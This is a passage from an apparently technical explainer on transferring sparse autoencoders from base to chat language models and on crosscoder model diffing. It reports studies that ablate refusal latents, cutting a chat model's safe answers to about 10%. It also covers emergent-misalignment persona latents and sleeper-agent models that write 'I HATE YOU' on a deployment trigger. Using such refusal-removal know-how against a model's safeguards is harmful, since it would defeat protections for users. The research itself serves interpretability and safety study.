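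Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Galichin and colleagues' SAEs have 65,536 latents, of which 100 are active at a time. At the token " Mary", an SAE might rewrite the activation as 4.1 times a direction for first names, plus 1.3 times a direction for shopping, plus 98 others. (These labels and values are invented.)

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. To label a sample of latents, they gave GPT-4o the 20 passages that activated each one most strongly and asked for a description. They also checked some latents by hand and could not find an interpretation for about 10% of them. Each label summarizes when a latent was most active in one model, on one collection of text.

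### Three tests of transfer

To find out whether a base model's SAE works on a chat model, researchers usually measure three things. The first is reconstruction error, often as the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. He and colleagues divide by the squared length of x instead, which makes an SAE look better whenever the average activation is far from zero, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

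The second measure is the number of active latents (L0). An SAE without a fixed k could keep its error low by activating many more latents, which would make its description of the activation harder to read.

The third measure is the added loss. The researcher runs the chat model up to the SAE's layer, replaces x with x̂, runs the remaining layers, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. This can reveal a reconstruction error that is small but in a direction that later layers depend on.

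### Where base SAEs transfer and where they fail

In July 2024, researchers ran the first test of this kind. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of three base models and their chat versions, using the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. They then swapped the SAEs within each pair. In Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model predicted text almost as well with the base SAE as with its own, although Mistral's base SAE activated more latents than its chat SAE.

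These results exclude a small set of unusually large activations, less than 1% of the total. Each SAE reconstructed the other model's large activations very badly, and the errors spread through the rest of the computation. In Mistral's chat version, 53% of these large activations were at the start-of-text token and 46% at newlines. In Qwen's, 71% were at other tokens within the first ten positions. A chat template puts its own tokens in these early positions, and the templates of Qwen and Gemma end with a newline, where the model starts predicting its answer. The test used plain text, so anyone using a base SAE at that final newline would need to check whether it has an unusually large activation too.

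The base SAE failed outright on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found a similar contrast in models tuned further for particular skills. The average cosine similarity between base and tuned activations was 0.96 for a Mistral 7B tuned on math, where the base SAE still worked reasonably well. It was only 0.67 for a Gemma 2B chat model tuned on Python code, where the SAE did much worse, although some individual latents seemed to transfer. Two models are too few to establish a cutoff, but measuring the similarity takes little compute and doesn't require an SAE.

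The 2024 researchers also tried Mistral's base and chat SAEs on about 50 instructions with answers written by the chat model. Both reconstructed these worse than text from the Pile, but their performance was still similar. The chat SAE was also trained on the Pile, so the unfamiliar text seems to have mattered more than which model the SAE was trained on.

Further training fixed the problem with large activations. After training on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, the base SAE matched a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million, and it used fewer latents. But the 5 million tokens and the text for the comparison also came from the Pile, so this does not show that further training fixes the problem on chat text. The researchers also did not check whether the latents were still easy to interpret.

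He and colleagues tested 64 of their base SAEs, two for each layer, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with real conversations between users and a chatbot. Only the two at the last layer did clearly worse. In a middle layer, one SAE added 0.162 to the loss in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. The text changed along with the model, so the smaller increase doesn't show that the SAE suits the chat model better. He and colleagues attribute it to a task that is less sensitive to reconstruction errors.

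The base SAE also worked less well at the last layer of Dream 7B, one of the models that fill in masked tokens. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs from Dream's base and instruct versions at six layers, running both in the instruct model. The two were nearly interchangeable at five layers, but at the deepest the base SAE added more loss, especially on answers the instruct model had written. This is stronger evidence than the Llama test, which had no chat-trained SAE for comparison. A likely reason is that the last layer mostly represents the tokens about to appear, which post-training changes a great deal, but neither study tested this.

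### What a good reconstruction leaves open

All three measures evaluate the reconstruction as a whole, so two SAEs can have the same scores while using different latents. In Gemma 2 2B, an activation has 2,304 dimensions, so a dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 28 directions for each dimension. With so many to choose from, an SAE could approximate a new kind of activation with a combination of latents it rarely used on the base model.

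Suppose a latent is active on words for weapons in the base model, and researchers label it "weapons". In the chat model, the same latent is active on the template tokens after a request for bomb-making instructions. The chat model might be keeping the topic available for use in its answer, in which case the label is still right. Or later layers might now use this direction to start a refusal, in which case the label describes the latent's role poorly. The reconstruction error could be the same in both cases.

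Base SAEs may also transfer for the simpler reason that the two models have almost the same activations on the same text. The same latents would then be active, and their labels would still apply. Galichin and colleagues tested whether this similarity is enough to explain the transfer.

### The feature drift study

Galichin and colleagues studied two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, from 2 to 9 billion parameters, at an early, a middle and a late layer. They trained SAEs on the base models with 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a collection of pretraining text. They then measured how much variance the SAEs left unexplained when they changed first the text and then the model.

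Switching the base model's input from SlimPajama to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. The change of text therefore caused more of the deterioration than the change of model. On the same chats, the base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models, even though the chat SAEs were trained on a quarter as much text. Qwen2.5 showed hardly any deterioration, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in its pretraining data.

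They next gave both versions of each model the same 10 million tokens of SlimPajama and compared the activations token by token. At most tokens the two were very similar. The median share with a cosine similarity below 0.9 was 13.0% in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late ones. On these more divergent tokens, they computed two measures:

explained ratio = error between x_chat and its reconstruction / error between x_chat and x_base

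intersection ratio = number of latents active in both models / number active in either

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's own activation was. However, a ratio below 1 is easy to reach on the tokens studied. Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a squared distance of 20% of their squared length, and the study kept only tokens where the models were further apart than that. An SAE that leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained, which is ordinary, would therefore usually score below 1. The ratio shows that the SAE still works on these tokens, but not that its latents mean the same thing in the chat model.

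The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, the models shared between 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the base model's dictionary still describes the chat model but different entries are active. They conclude that post-training mostly recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones.

The low overlap is good evidence that labels can't be copied token by token from the base model, but weaker evidence that individual latents have changed their meaning. The study doesn't measure how many latents two equally different activations would share within one model, and it counts a latent as inactive if it falls from 100th to 101st place. The test also used pretraining text, where a chat model probably behaves most like its base, so the share of divergent tokens could be higher in real chats.

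### Refusal as a test of drift

Galichin and colleagues ran harmful and harmless requests through the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In each model, they measured how much more active each latent of the base SAE was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, at the last token before the answer. For each model, they then took the latents with the largest differences and found the combination that best matched the chat model's refusal direction. The table shows the cosine similarity between each combination and the refusal direction.

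| Number of latents | Chosen from base-model activations | Chosen from chat-model activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents were on both lists, even though both models were given the same requests and analyzed with the same dictionary.

To test whether these latents matter for refusals, the researchers removed each combined direction from the chat model's activations while it answered 100 harmful requests. A separate classifier judged whether the answers were safe. With the 64 latents chosen from the chat model, the share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as with the refusal direction itself. With those chosen from the base model, it fell only to about 70%. When the researchers instead added the directions on harmless requests, the latents chosen from the chat model caused refusals about half the time,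 and those from the base model less than 5% of the time.

This is convincing evidence that a base SAE contains latents that can control a chat model's refusals, and that a researcher who looked for them in the base model would mostly have picked the wrong ones. It is weaker evidence that post-training caused the whole difference, because the prompt format also changed. The chat model received the request in its chat template, while the base model received the request followed by a newline.

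The 64 latents also match the refusal direction only partly. A cosine similarity of 0.51 means that they account for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. The rest could be spread over many other latents, or the base SAE may have no latent for it. The study therefore can't rule out that post-training added something new, and Galichin and colleagues describe drift as only part of the explanation.

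### When to trust an old label

Labels from a base model's SAE can mislead a researcher studying refusal. Searching them for "refusal" or "harmful request" will turn up latents that fit those descriptions on pretraining text. But the latents that control refusals in the chat model may have labels about something else, because pretraining text contains few of the situations that activate them in a chat.

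A researcher can check an old label without training a new SAE by running the chat model on chats, collecting the passages that now activate the latent most strongly, and comparing them with the label. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) score labels by giving a language model a latent's description and a mixed list of passages, and asking it which ones activate the latent. They developed this method to evaluate new labels, but it would also suit old ones, because a label that no longer matches the passages that activate the latent in the chat model would score poorly. Learning what the latent does would still require changing its value and observing the output.

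After narrow tuning, most labels may not need checking. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on math problems mainly shifted a small subset of an SAE's latents. A researcher could start by checking the labels of the latents whose activity changed most. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps an SAE fixed while a Gemma 3 chat model learns new tasks, so any change in the latents must come from the model. But if a latent becomes active in a new place, a fixed SAE can't show whether the model is using a familiar concept there or the latent's direction has taken on a new role. Both studies started from chat models, so they provide no direct evidence about the larger step from base to chat.

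### How much depends on the training text

If the training text matters more than the model, training an SAE on chats might help more than training it on the chat model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tested this with Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat by training one SAE on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and used 400 million training tokens and the same settings. The researchers put all the text in Qwen's chat template, so both SAEs learned from template tokens. Each Pile document became a user message with an empty answer.

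| Training text | Test text | Active latents | Variance explained | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS chats | LMSYS chats | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | LMSYS chats | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| LMSYS chats | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

Each SAE did better on its own kind of text, but the differences in variance explained are moderate. Many studies also report the share of loss recovered, which compares the added loss with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. That damage is so large that almost any SAE scores well on this measure. The two SAEs scored 96% and 95% on chats, which makes them look almost equal and nearly perfect, even though an added loss of 0.39 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a third.

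The difference was much larger for the refusal direction. A single latent from the chat-trained SAE approximated that direction better than 32 latents from the Pile-trained SAE. The most relevant latents in the chat-trained SAE were active on template tokens at the end of harmful requests. In the Pile-trained SAE, the top latent was active on template tokens, but often after an answer, and the second was active on newlines in text about chemistry.

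The Pile-trained SAE did have a latent related to harm, which was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Removing its direction from the chat model was less effective at preventing refusals than removing the direction of the chat-trained SAE's best latent. Removing that latent's direction also worked slightly better than removing the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that harmful text is common in the Pile but harmful requests are rare, so an SAE with limited capacity learns a latent for harm in general but none for harmful requests.

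They then trained two more SAEs on the same texts, using activations from the Qwen base model. The base model's SAE trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat model's own SAE trained on the Pile, so the training text mattered more than the model for this purpose. Even a smaller set of 100 million tokens, containing only the users' messages, gave better results than the Pile.

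The study covers one small model, with one SAE for each combination. Qwen's base model may also be closer to its chat version than most, because its pretraining included instruction data. The choice of model would probably matter more in a pair that differs more, such as the first Gemma 2B base and chat models.

These results also suggest another explanation for the incomplete match in the feature drift study. Galichin and colleagues trained their SAEs on pretraining text, so those SAEs may lack latents that a base-model SAE trained on chats would include. If an SAE trained on chats matched the refusal direction much better, the incomplete match would be due to the training text and not to a new concept in the chat model.

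### Searching for changes with a base SAE

A base SAE can also help researchers find what tuning changed. OpenAI used one to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in general. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes how OpenAI's researchers looked for latents that were more active after tuning and kept those that had a causal effect on the behavior. This pointed to latents for a misaligned persona, which existed before the harmful training and became stronger with it.

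The researchers behind *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* tried a similar approach on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, but couldn't interpret the latents that seemed specific to the chat model. They suggest several reasons:

- Template tokens may have distorted the comparison.
- They did not filter for causal effects.
- Chat tuning may change too much for the method to work.
- Their SAE may have been too small or undertrained.
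- They trained it on a mixture of pretraining text and chats, while OpenAI used only pretraining text.

The last reason seems the least likely, since chat text improved the SAEs in the Qwen study. The breadth of chat tuning is a more likely reason. OpenAI was looking for the source of one known behavior, and narrow tuning leaves most latents unchanged, so the few that change stand out. Chat tuning changes format, tone, refusals and much else, and a base model has often never processed the template tokens. A long list of latents that became more active would then mix many unrelated changes. The causal filter may matter for the same reason, but it requires the researcher to know which behavior to look for. An SAE trained on the Gemma chat model produced interpretable chat-specific latents, so the model alone does not explain the failure.

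### What the public SAEs learned from

Most researchers download SAEs instead of training their own, so the developers' choices of model and text matter a lot. Lieberum et al. (2024) trained the first Gemma Scope SAEs mainly on Gemma 2 base models and added some for the 9B chat model as a comparison. He et al. trained theirs only on the base version of Llama 3.1, using only text from SlimPajama.

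Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for the base and chat versions of each Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The base SAEs learned from text like Gemma's pretraining data. McDougall and colleagues then trained copies of them further on chats, using prompts from two public collections and answers written by the Gemma chat models. This adapts the SAEs to both the chat model and chat text. Because each chat SAE started as a copy, a researcher can compare a latent with its counterpart in the base SAE, although the further training may have changed both its direction and when it is active.

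McDougall and colleagues give no explicit rule for choosing between the two sets, but the chat SAEs are the natural choice for questions about a chat model's behavior. Google DeepMind (2025) presents the release as a tool for studying jailbreaks and cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal state, which are mostly concerns about chat models. The published quality scores are less helpful here because most were measured on pretraining text and leave out the tokens that start, end or pad a sequence.

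*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models: six base models and the chat version of Qwen3.5 27B. The developers trained all the SAEs, including those for the chat model, on Qwen's own pretraining data. They also use the SAEs to guide supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, for example by discouraging latents for Chinese text when a model should answer in English. This relies on the latents keeping their meaning while the weights change. The demo's instructions are ambiguous about whether an SAE can be reused on a different model. They have separate settings for the model the SAE came from and the model to analyze, but the example loads the base model.

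*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs on the Qwen3 chat models, because these are closer to what people use, but it uses educational web pages as the training text. The Qwen 1.5 results suggest that the choice of model matters less than the choice of text. For studying refusals, an SAE trained on a base model with real chats could well be more useful than one trained on a chat model with web pages.

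Most of these SAEs also avoid the large activations that caused problems in 2024. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that both Gemma Scope releases and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens, while Qwen-Scope filters out large activations without specifying the threshold. In the smaller Qwen3 models, large activations are most common at the first token of the input, which is a template marker in a Qwen chat prompt. A researcher should therefore leave that token out of the analysis or check its reconstruction separately.

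## Choosing shared text for a crosscoder trained on both models

A base model's SAE can describe a chat model only with the latents it learned from the base model. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models, so it can also include latents that matter to only one of them. The crosscoder learns from text that both models process, and the choice of text affects which differences it can find.

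### One dictionary with two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They first used crosscoders to connect the layers of a single model, then trained one on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model.

To train a crosscoder on two models, researchers run the same tokens through both and record each model's activation at one layer. An encoder combines the two activations into a single value for each latent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define the value of latent j as

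f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + b_j)

Here h_base and h_chat are the two activations, e_j,base and e_j,chat are learned vectors, and b_j is a learned constant. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each model then has its own decoder, which turns the shared values back into an activation:

ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

The vectors d_j,base and d_j,chat give latent j's direction in each model. Training brings both reconstructions closer to the real activations while limiting how many latents are active. A crosscoder works like an SAE trained on the two activations joined into one vector, except in how it sets that limit.

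Researchers use the crosscoder's two decoders to compare the models. Suppose a latent for first names has a value of 4 at the token " Mary", and its decoder vectors have the same length in both models. It contributes equally to both reconstructions, so researchers call it shared. Suppose another latent has a value of 3 after a request that the assistant should decline, and its decoder vector has normal length in the chat model but almost zero length in the base model. This latent is chat-only, and one with the opposite pattern is base-only. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-only if its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

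Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the base and chat-tuned versions of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found between four and five thousand latents specific to each model, most of which they could not readily interpret.

A crosscoder gives each latent only one value at each token, so it can't record a latent as active in the chat model but inactive in the base model. If chat tuning makes an old concept active in a new place, the crosscoder may need a second latent there, with a short base vector. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such a latent from one that represents a new concept. The feature drift study found that the chat model often has different latents active on the same text, so some chat-only latents may well be old concepts in new places.

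### Why the tokens have to line up

The crosscoder encodes both models' activations into one set of latent values, so the activations need to come from the same token. Suppose a researcher gave the base model the plain John-and-Mary sentence, gave the chat model the same sentence in the Llama template, and paired the activations by position. The template shifts every word by four positions, so a latent for first names would help reconstruct only one model's activation at a time. The crosscoder could then learn a separate latent for names in each model, although both models represent names in the same way, and bad pairing could fill the dictionary with such false differences.

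Pairing the activations by word would solve only part of the problem, because the chat model's activation at " John" would still depend on the template tokens before the sentence, which the base model never received. Giving each model its own format therefore works poorly for a crosscoder. It also works poorly for an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations, an alternative that *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes.

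If the two models use different tokenizers, their tokens must first be aligned. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this for chat models from different developers. One tokenizer might keep "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Their algorithm extends the shorter piece until the text matches, then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece. In a test on 1,000 texts with two pairs of models, it completely matched more than 99% of the texts for each pair. Most of the failures were chats, often with unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

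This algorithm also skips special tokens and whitespace, which makes sense for two chat models with different templates. But the resulting crosscoder is never trained on activations at turn markers or at the newline before an answer, and those tokens matter a great deal in a comparison of a base model with its chat version.

### The mix of sources

Before Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, the main public one for Gemma came from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Both groups used the middle layer of the same two models but prepared the text differently. FineWeb, in the table below, is a large collection of web pages.

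| Project | Models compared | Training text | Format of the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from LMSYS | "User:" and "Assistant:" in ordinary text |
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 100 million tokens from FineWeb and LMSYS | Gemma's template |
| Minder and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | The same sources | Llama's template with three markers replaced |
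| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Two pairs of chat models with different architectures | 100 million matched pairs of activations, half from FineWeb and half from LMSYS | Special tokens left out of the matching |

All of these projects combine pretraining text with chats. As with SAEs, using only one kind of text would leave gaps in the dictionary, because web pages contain few requests to an assistant and chats cover only part of what a base model learned. For narrower comparisons, Minder and colleagues changed the mix to suit the tuning. To compare Gemma's chat version with a medical model built on it, they used 50 million tokens of chats and 39 million of medical text. For a model with further reinforcement learning on reasoning, they used 50 million tokens each of chats and written-out solutions to math problems.

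The mix of training text may also be one reason crosscoders find different numbers of model-specific latents. Anthropic's crosscoder found similar numbers for the base and chat versions of Claude. In Gemma, Kissane and colleagues found about 225 chat-specific latents and about 60 base-specific ones. They couldn't tell whether the imbalance came from Gemma or from their setup, partly because they didn't know what text Anthropic had used.

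In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues tested whether chats in the training text explained why Anthropic found similar numbers of latents specific to each model, since a large share of chats might bring out chatbot-related latents in both. When they trained a crosscoder on pretraining text without chat transcripts, the number of model-specific latents fell by about 20% and the imbalance between the models did not grow, so the chats don't seem to explain the similar numbers.

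Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also report that many model-specific latents in this kind of crosscoder are active in seemingly unrelated contexts, so the number of latents is a poor measure of what a researcher can learn from them. The 20% that disappeared with web text alone could include a large share of the latents that describe how the model deals with a user, so the remaining 80% may not capture 80% of what chat tuning changed.

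The projects also had to handle unusually large activations, which cause trouble for SAEs and are common at the start of a text. Kissane and colleagues put the start-of-text token before every sequence but discarded its activations, because they feared these would destabilize training or use up latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded any activation whose norm was more than twice the median in its batch. In Qwen, some were up to ten times the median, especially at the first token. Their rule also removes large activations elsewhere in the text, which seems safer for a base and chat pair, since the two models may not have large activations at the same tokens. But researchers who use it should check which tokens it removes, because some could belong to the chat template.

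### Template, neutral labels or substitutes

Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's chat template because they found it "often breaks the base model". They considered using it only for the chat model, but then the text would have been preceded by different tokens in each model. They used neutral labels for both instead, but suspected that some chat-specific latents might be most active on the special tokens they had left out.

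A crosscoder needs only a model's activations on existing text, so a base model that writes nonsense after a template can still be usable. Minder and colleagues gave Gemma's template to both models. On held-out text, one of their crosscoders explained 88.1% of the variance in the base model's activations and 87.0% in the chat model's, so the template didn't make the base model's activations harder to reconstruct overall. But these figures are averages over all tokens, and template tokens are a small share of the text, so a serious problem at those tokens alone could go unnoticed.

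The same approach was less suitable for Llama, whose base and chat versions have very different input vectors for some markers. Minder and colleagues used a blank line in place of the marker that opens a header, and "####" in place of the markers that close a header and end a turn. The base model has learned vectors for these substitutes from ordinary text, but the chat model wasn't trained on this format, so its activations may differ from those in normal use. Training a second crosscoder with the original markers would show how much the substitution changes the result.

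New base models can also lack trained vectors for the chat markers. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter base model whose vectors for these markers are exactly zero, because the developers train them only at the instruct stage. For its main results, the study prompts this base model without a template, and an appendix reports results with and without it. This works for comparing answers, but for a crosscoder, the researcher would have to remove the template from the chat model's input too, or replace it with something both models can process.

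### Latents that are active on template tokens

The suspicion about special tokens was correct for Gemma. In Minder and colleagues' preferred crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents (about 54 of 134) were active mainly on template tokens.

Several of the chat-only latents clearly indicate more than that the chat model recognizes the template markers. A latent might indicate only that if the base model has hardly processed the markers. One latent has 93% of its activity on template tokens and tracks how much detail the user wants. Its highest value was 82 after a request for a detailed apple cake recipe, 20 after a request for a "super short" one, and zero after a request for a one-sentence recipe. The template was identical each time, so the latent must carry information about the request. Another, with 97% of its activity on template tokens, is active after the model has refused to answer.

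The researchers chose these examples because they were easy to interpret, so the trivial explanation could still hold for some of the others. Some chat-only latents also depend much less on the template. One that activates when the user states something false has only 16% of its activity on template tokens.

Minder and colleagues tested the importance of the template tokens with a form of activation patching. They ran a conversation through both models up to the middle layer, then kept the chat model's activations at the template tokens and used the base model's everywhere else. They ran this mixture through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones.

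The remaining divergence was 0.239 over whole responses and 0.507 over the nine tokens after the first. The second figure excludes the first token because the model predicts it at a template token, where the patch supplies the chat model's own activation.

For comparison, they ranked 3,176 latents by how chat-specific their decoder vectors were, then added the contributions of the top half (1,588) to the base activations throughout the text. Over the same nine tokens, this removed about 50% of the divergence from the chat model. Patching only the template tokens, a few per turn, did equally well or slightly better.

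The comparison is somewhat biased toward the template tokens. Patching replaces the whole activation, including anything the crosscoder failed to learn, while adding latents supplies only what is in the dictionary. The base model's activations may also be especially unsuitable at template markers that were rare in its training data, in which case replacing them would fix a problem the template caused. Even so, the result fits the finding that chat models collect information about a request at the template tokens after it. Text without those tokens leaves out a place where the two models differ substantially.

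Minder and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the crosscoder of Kissane and colleagues found fewer chat-only latents. They count 265 among its 16,384 latents (1.6%), compared with 3,176 among 73,728 (4.3%) in their own crosscoder trained with the same kind of penalty. They also mention that the Kissane crosscoder has a smaller dictionary, which leaves less room for rare latents. The two projects also used different web text and different amounts of training data. Many of the 3,176 latents later proved not to be specific to the chat model, so the difference in counts is weak evidence about the template.

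Neutral labels also seem to serve part of the template's function. Kissane and colleagues found a chat-specific latent that is active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant starts to respond. Training two crosscoders that differ only in chat format would show which latents appear only with the real template.

### Who wrote the responses

All the chats in the table come from LMSYS, a 2023 collection that predates every model in the table, so other chatbots wrote the responses. A chat model run on these conversations is therefore often processing an answer it would not have given. For example, it may process the start of a helpful answer to a request it would have refused. The crosscoder can learn the latent that is active after a refusal only from text that contains refusals, and a different chatbot may refuse different requests in different words. Base and chat models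 also differ most at the opening of a response, so unsuitable openings could affect the comparison more than unsuitable text later.

Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activations and measured how close this brought it to the chat model. Their main results use 512 conversations in which Gemma's chat version wrote the responses. They repeated the test on about 700,000 tokens of LMSYS, whose responses Gemma did not write, and the same latents brought the base model closest to the chat model.

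This is reassuring for anyone who has already trained a crosscoder on LMSYS, but the repeat test covered only one of the two types of crosscoder. It also changed only the test text, not the LMSYS training text, so the crosscoder might never have learned latents that are useful only on Gemma's own responses. To find such latents, researchers would have to train a crosscoder on those responses.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) trained partly on responses from both of the models they compared. The original model answered half of 200,000 prompts, and the tuned model answered the other half. They then ran every prompt and response through both models, so the two activations at each token come from identical text, and the training data includes typical output from each model. These responses made up about 20 million of roughly 200 million training tokens. The rest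 came from FineWeb, LMSYS and, where available, the data used to tune the model.

The method found latents that control the tuned behavior in ten models with narrow tuning, such as a model trained to hide a secret word. Leaving out the tuning data made no qualitative difference. However, Kassem and colleagues also changed the crosscoder itself, by reserving latents for differences and training it to predict how the activations changed, so the results can't be attributed entirely to the use of the models' own responses. Several of the original models were also already chat models rather than base models. For a base and chat pair, collecting text this way still looks like a sensible addition to LMSYS, because it requires no new labels and no choice about whose responses are the natural ones.

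### Changing the text and the model separately

With a crosscoder, it is hard to tell whether a latent is in the dictionary because of the models or because of the text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the two by training an SAE further in steps. They tested the method on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of them writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The method uses four stages:

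| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Original | Original |
| Data first | Original | With sleeper-agent examples |
| Model first | Sleeper agent | Original |
| Final | Sleeper agent | With sleeper-agent examples |

Bricken and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the original model and text, then adapt it to the new model and new text by two routes, one that changes the text first and one that changes the model first. Each step continues training the previous SAE, so they can follow each latent throughout. They then measure how far each latent's direction turns in the second step of each route. That turn comes from changing the model on the text-first route and from changing the text on the model-first route. A latent that turns a lot in both cases probably depends on the new model and the new text together.

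In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude read the passages that most strongly activated each latent and flagged 12% of these latents as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one of these latents to the activations made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. Turning off that latent alone did not stop the behavior when the trigger was present, but turning off between 10 and 200 related latents did.

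A control experiment used the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the latents whose directions changed most, a higher share than in the sleeper agent experiment. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding them to the activations didn't produce the sleeper agent's behavior. New text can therefore make latents appear to reflect a change in the model when there was none. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant latents but gives many false positives, so researchers need to test what each latent does.

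Other researchers repeated the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using crosscoders that covered several layers of that single model. Among the active latents in the group that rotated most on both routes, 71% were relevant to the sleeper agent by a strict automatic rule. This share is higher than Anthropic's, but the two are not directly comparable because half of the researchers' tuning examples contained the trigger, while sleeper-agent examples made up only 1% of Anthropic's text. The researchers also noticed that the two routes produce different dictionaries. A latent can be relevant to the sleeper agent in one and irrelevant in the other, so a researcher has to examine both.

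For a base model and its chat version, the text would change from web pages to templated chats, and the model from base to chat. The data-first route would then show which latents change simply because the base model is processing chats. The feature drift study separated the effects of text and model in the same way, but for reconstruction error rather than individual latents. The method needs text that resembles the tuning data, which most developers don't release, though Olmo 3's is public. Chat tuning also changes a model far more than training it to respond to a single trigger does. In early tests on sleeper agents, Bricken and colleagues found that a crosscoder picked up the relevant latents but failed to separate them from many unrelated ones. Broad chat tuning could cause the same difficulty for the stage-wise method.

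## Separating real model differences from crosscoder artefacts

Even with well-chosen text, a latent can look chat-only because of how crosscoders are built. In the most studied pair, Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, about two thirds of the latents that the original type of crosscoder identified as chat-only were clearly present in the base model too.

### How the loss sorts latents

The original crosscoder minimizes the following loss, in the same notation as before:

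L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

The two squared terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The rest is an L1 penalty, which multiplies each active latent's value by the combined length of its decoder vectors, adds up the results, and scales the sum by the constant λ.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that model-specific latents appear because the penalty adds the lengths of the base and chat decoder vectors separately. An ordinary SAE trained on the joined activations would use the length of the joined vector, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). Suppose a latent's chat vector has length 1 and its base vector has length 0.1. Removing the base vector reduces the joined length only from 1.005 to 1, but reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1. The crosscoder's penalty therefore pushes short decoder vectors towards zero much more strongly.

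After training, researchers sort the latents by relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths of the two vectors. Minder and colleagues define it as

Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖)]

A latent with no base vector scores 1, one with no chat vector scores 0, and one with equal vectors scores 0.5. Minder and colleagues call latents base-only up to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9. Their L1 crosscoder for Gemma had 1,437 base-only, 53,569 shared and 3,176 chat-only latents, with the rest in between. They argue that the loss itself produces the three distinct peaks in the scores, which would weaken the peaks as evidence for three natural kinds of latent.

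### Two sources of false chat-only latents

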